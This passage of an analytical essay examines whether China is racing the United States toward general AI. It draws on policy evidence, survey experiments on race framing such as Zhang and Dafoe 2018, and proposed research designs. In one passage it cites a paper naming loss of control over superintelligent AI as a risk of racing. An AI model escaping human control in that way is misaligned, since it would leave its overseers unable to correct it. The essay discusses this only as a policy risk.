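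If China isn't racing to build artificial general intelligence, American talk of a race needs an explanation other than China's actions. In The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that the race was real but was between American companies.

Their evidence came from Chinese policy. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that current methods would lead to general AI soon, and the leadership had not made general AI a national target. Beijing wanted factories, hospitals and small firms to use AI, which would help the economy move away from cheap exports. It had increased the supply of computing power for companies but showed no sign of starting a Manhattan-style project. It had also promised an oversight system for AI safety.

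Transformer adds that the government had made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state project would require. It also notes that Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that the two countries are rivals. He calls the fiction dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling if Chinese leaders came to believe that America was racing and decided they had to race too.

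Some of this evidence is now dated. Ten days after The Wire China published the article, the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, described his company's path to artificial superintelligence. In March 2026, China's new Five-Year Plan said that the country would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer fairly reads this as a cautious phrase that commits China to no particular method, but the goal was missing from the earlier AI+ Initiative, the main plan for spreading AI through the economy. On the other hand, Beijing has been slow to let companies buy H200 chips, and a government determined to reach superintelligence first would presumably take the best chips it could get.

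The American controls also make Chinese intentions harder to read. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Transformer that China's strategy of spreading AI through industry suits a country with less advanced computing power. So Chinese laboratories may be pursuing efficiency and industrial uses partly because Washington has kept the best chips from them. If so, China's apparent lack of interest in a race reflects its limited computing power as much as its preferences, and it might race if the controls ended.

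Alvin Graylin takes a middle position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He accepts that the competition and its risks are real but thinks that describing it as a race with one decisive finish line leaves too much out. If he is right, rivalry would explain why Americans worry about Chinese AI, but not why they came to see the competition as a race for a single prize.

### The Triple Risk paper

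Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe three dangers of a race to superintelligence: the United States might lose to China, the race might start a war, or both countries might lose control of what they built. Only the third is new, since earlier arms races carried the first two. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home, so even winning might not bring the safety that advocates of racing expect.

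They also doubt that the race has begun. They do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they read the H200 sales as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently either. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, and they compare this lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats.

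The paper warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, yet it also says that the story has already taken hold in the United States and that China does not appear to be racing. So far, then, the story has not had the effect the paper warns of. The effect could be slow, or Chinese leaders may pay more attention to what the United States does than to what it says. The paper is an argument about what might happen, and its evidence cannot settle which explanation is right.

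A little testimony suggests that American words reach Chinese debates. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is the mechanism critics describe, but it is one person's remark, and Premier Li Qiang still called for global solidarity on AI at the same conference.

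The obstacles that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke list are mostly actions rather than words. The network of testing institutes left China out, the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, and export controls made joint work harder. All three would remain if American officials stopped talking about a race. Removing them would test China's willingness to cooperate better than changing how officials talk.

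### Experiments that changed the wording

A survey experiment separates the effect of words from the effect of rivalry. Researchers randomly assign people in the same country at the same time to read different texts, so any large difference between the groups' answers must come from the texts.

The closest experiment to the question here is an old one. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone in the relevant part of the survey first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

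- The nationalist text said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms-race text said that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity text gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements, one favouring more investment in military AI and the other favouring cooperation with China even if America gave up some advantages. The Center for the Governance of AI's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the messages had little effect overall. The exception was the arms-race text, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27% but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. The nationalist and common-humanity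 texts had no clear effect on either answer.

On its face this is bad news for everyone who thinks wording is powerful. The appeal to humanity did nothing measurable, and neither did the appeal to the nation. But small effects could easily have escaped notice. If the 2,000 people were split evenly into four groups, each had about 500. Treating the answers as a simple yes or no, the smallest difference such a study would usually detect is

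√(2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.089,

or about nine percentage points. (The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect.) A text that moved five people in every hundred would have looked like one that moved nobody.

The experiment also cannot show the effect of mentioning an arms race compared with not mentioning it, because every group read about the race, including the one that saw no article. It is also unclear why only one of two texts worked when both made the same point about war through different famous people. The arms-race text may have been better written, or respondents in 2018 may have trusted Musk more on this subject. Either explanation would tell us more about drafting and messengers than about securitization.

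People's support for building more military AI was almost unrelated to their support for cooperating with China (correlation −0.05), and many wanted both. Governments took a similar approach in November 2026.

More recent surveys either vary other factors or include no experiment. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested features of AI regulation in several countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. People who saw AI as riskier put more weight on safety than on innovation, but this doesn't show whether they would trust a rival. If governments follow public opinion, the United States and China, whose agreement matters most, would have the least encouragement to seek it.

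*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey, reports that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. They suggest this may reflect a security dilemma, in which people who think AI is dangerous want their own country to have it. The finding is a correlation, and the researchers did not test different wordings. But if fear of AI easily turns into a wish to be armed with it, the last of the five steps from alarm to agreement could fail.

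Poll results also depend on the question. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important that their country lead the world in AI. In an April 2026 poll described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters chose stricter rules over keeping the lead. These results are compatible because people can want to lead but still choose safety when they can't have both. Responses can also differ when the wording is the same. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of American voters agreed with the extinction statement in July 2023, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey.

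These studies measure public opinion rather than policy, and governments, not the public, negotiate with China. By spring 2026 most American voters wanted stricter AI rules even if they somewhat reduced the US lead, but federal bills were still stalled. People's stated opinions may not predict their own behaviour either. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, its chat program became the most downloaded app in both main American app stores.

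### Official speech

Studies of official speech get closer to the people who make policy. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed the academic and policy literature and found that treating AI as a security matter largely drives talk of an AI cold war. Their evidence is how scholars and commentators justify the phrase, so it explains the narrative's origins better than its effects.

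*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compares public statements from both countries. It quotes China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported testing AI systems according to their level of risk and discussing an international institution within the United Nations. These statements show that Beijing was already speaking of shared AI risks before 2024. But selected quotations can't show how common such language was, or whether Chinese officials used it at home. Abiri's argument that race talk keeps international initiatives weak has the same limitation, since it relies on selected examples such as Senator Ted Cruz's call to "outrace" China.

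Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's count of American texts is more systematic. But to test whether words change policy, researchers would need a regular count for both the US and Chinese governments over several years, with separate dates for speeches, accidents and policy decisions. No such count seems to exist.

### Designs that could do better

Researchers could test the effect of wording by repeating Zhang and Dafoe's survey experiment with better controls. One group would read nothing about a race. The other three would read about danger from the technology, danger from the rival, or both, in texts of the same length from the same unnamed source. Researchers would have to run the survey in both China and the United States, and detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,570 people in each group, or roughly 6,300 in each country. They could also ask some former officials the same questions,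 but there are too few of them to detect anything but a large effect.

Role-playing games measure decisions instead of opinions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that when players act for companies and states, races tend to emerge and cooperation is hard. Researchers could give every group the same payoffs and facts but change the opening briefing, so that some players read about a shared danger and others about a hostile rival. If players who read about a shared danger accepted inspections more often, the wording itself would have had an effect. Retired US and Chinese negotiators would make better players than students. Players don't risk losing an election or a war, so the effect might still be smaller or larger in real life.

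**Comparisons between subjects.** The United States and China also hold talks on drugs, trade and ships at sea. Better relations between the governments should help all of these talks, while alarm about AI should help mainly the AI talks. In a made-up example, officials meet twice a year on AI and four times on safety at sea. After a year of AI warnings, they meet five times on AI and six times on safety at sea. Better relations probably account for two of the three extra AI meetings, since meetings on safety at sea also rose by two, and the warnings account for at most one. The method assumes that the two subjects would have moved together without the warnings. It also can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of AI accidents, unless some accidents got little publicity.

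Comparing pairs of countries could help separate the effect of warnings from that of rivalry. The British, Australian, Chinese and American governments heard the same warnings in 2023 and 2026. If alarm increases cooperation whatever the relationship between countries, American cooperation on AI should have grown with China as well as with Britain and Australia. The membership of the network of testing institutes suggests that it grew far more among friendly countries. A careful comparison would have to account for friendly countries finding every kind of cooperation easier, and measure changes in cooperation rather than levels.

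Drafts and interviews could show what officials feared when they wrote a rule. Feldbaum learned from interviews that the people who designed PEPFAR had hardly mentioned security. A researcher could similarly ask who drafted the October 2022 controls, when, and whether early versions cited Chinese weapons, general AI or both. Many of the people involved have left government, and some would probably talk. For the incident channel, the useful evidence is what American and Chinese officials proposed to each other before the break-ins began in July 2026. A draft from that spring would show that the idea came before both the accidents and the loudest warnings. Chinese records will be much harder to get, and without them a study could explain only one side of the agreement.
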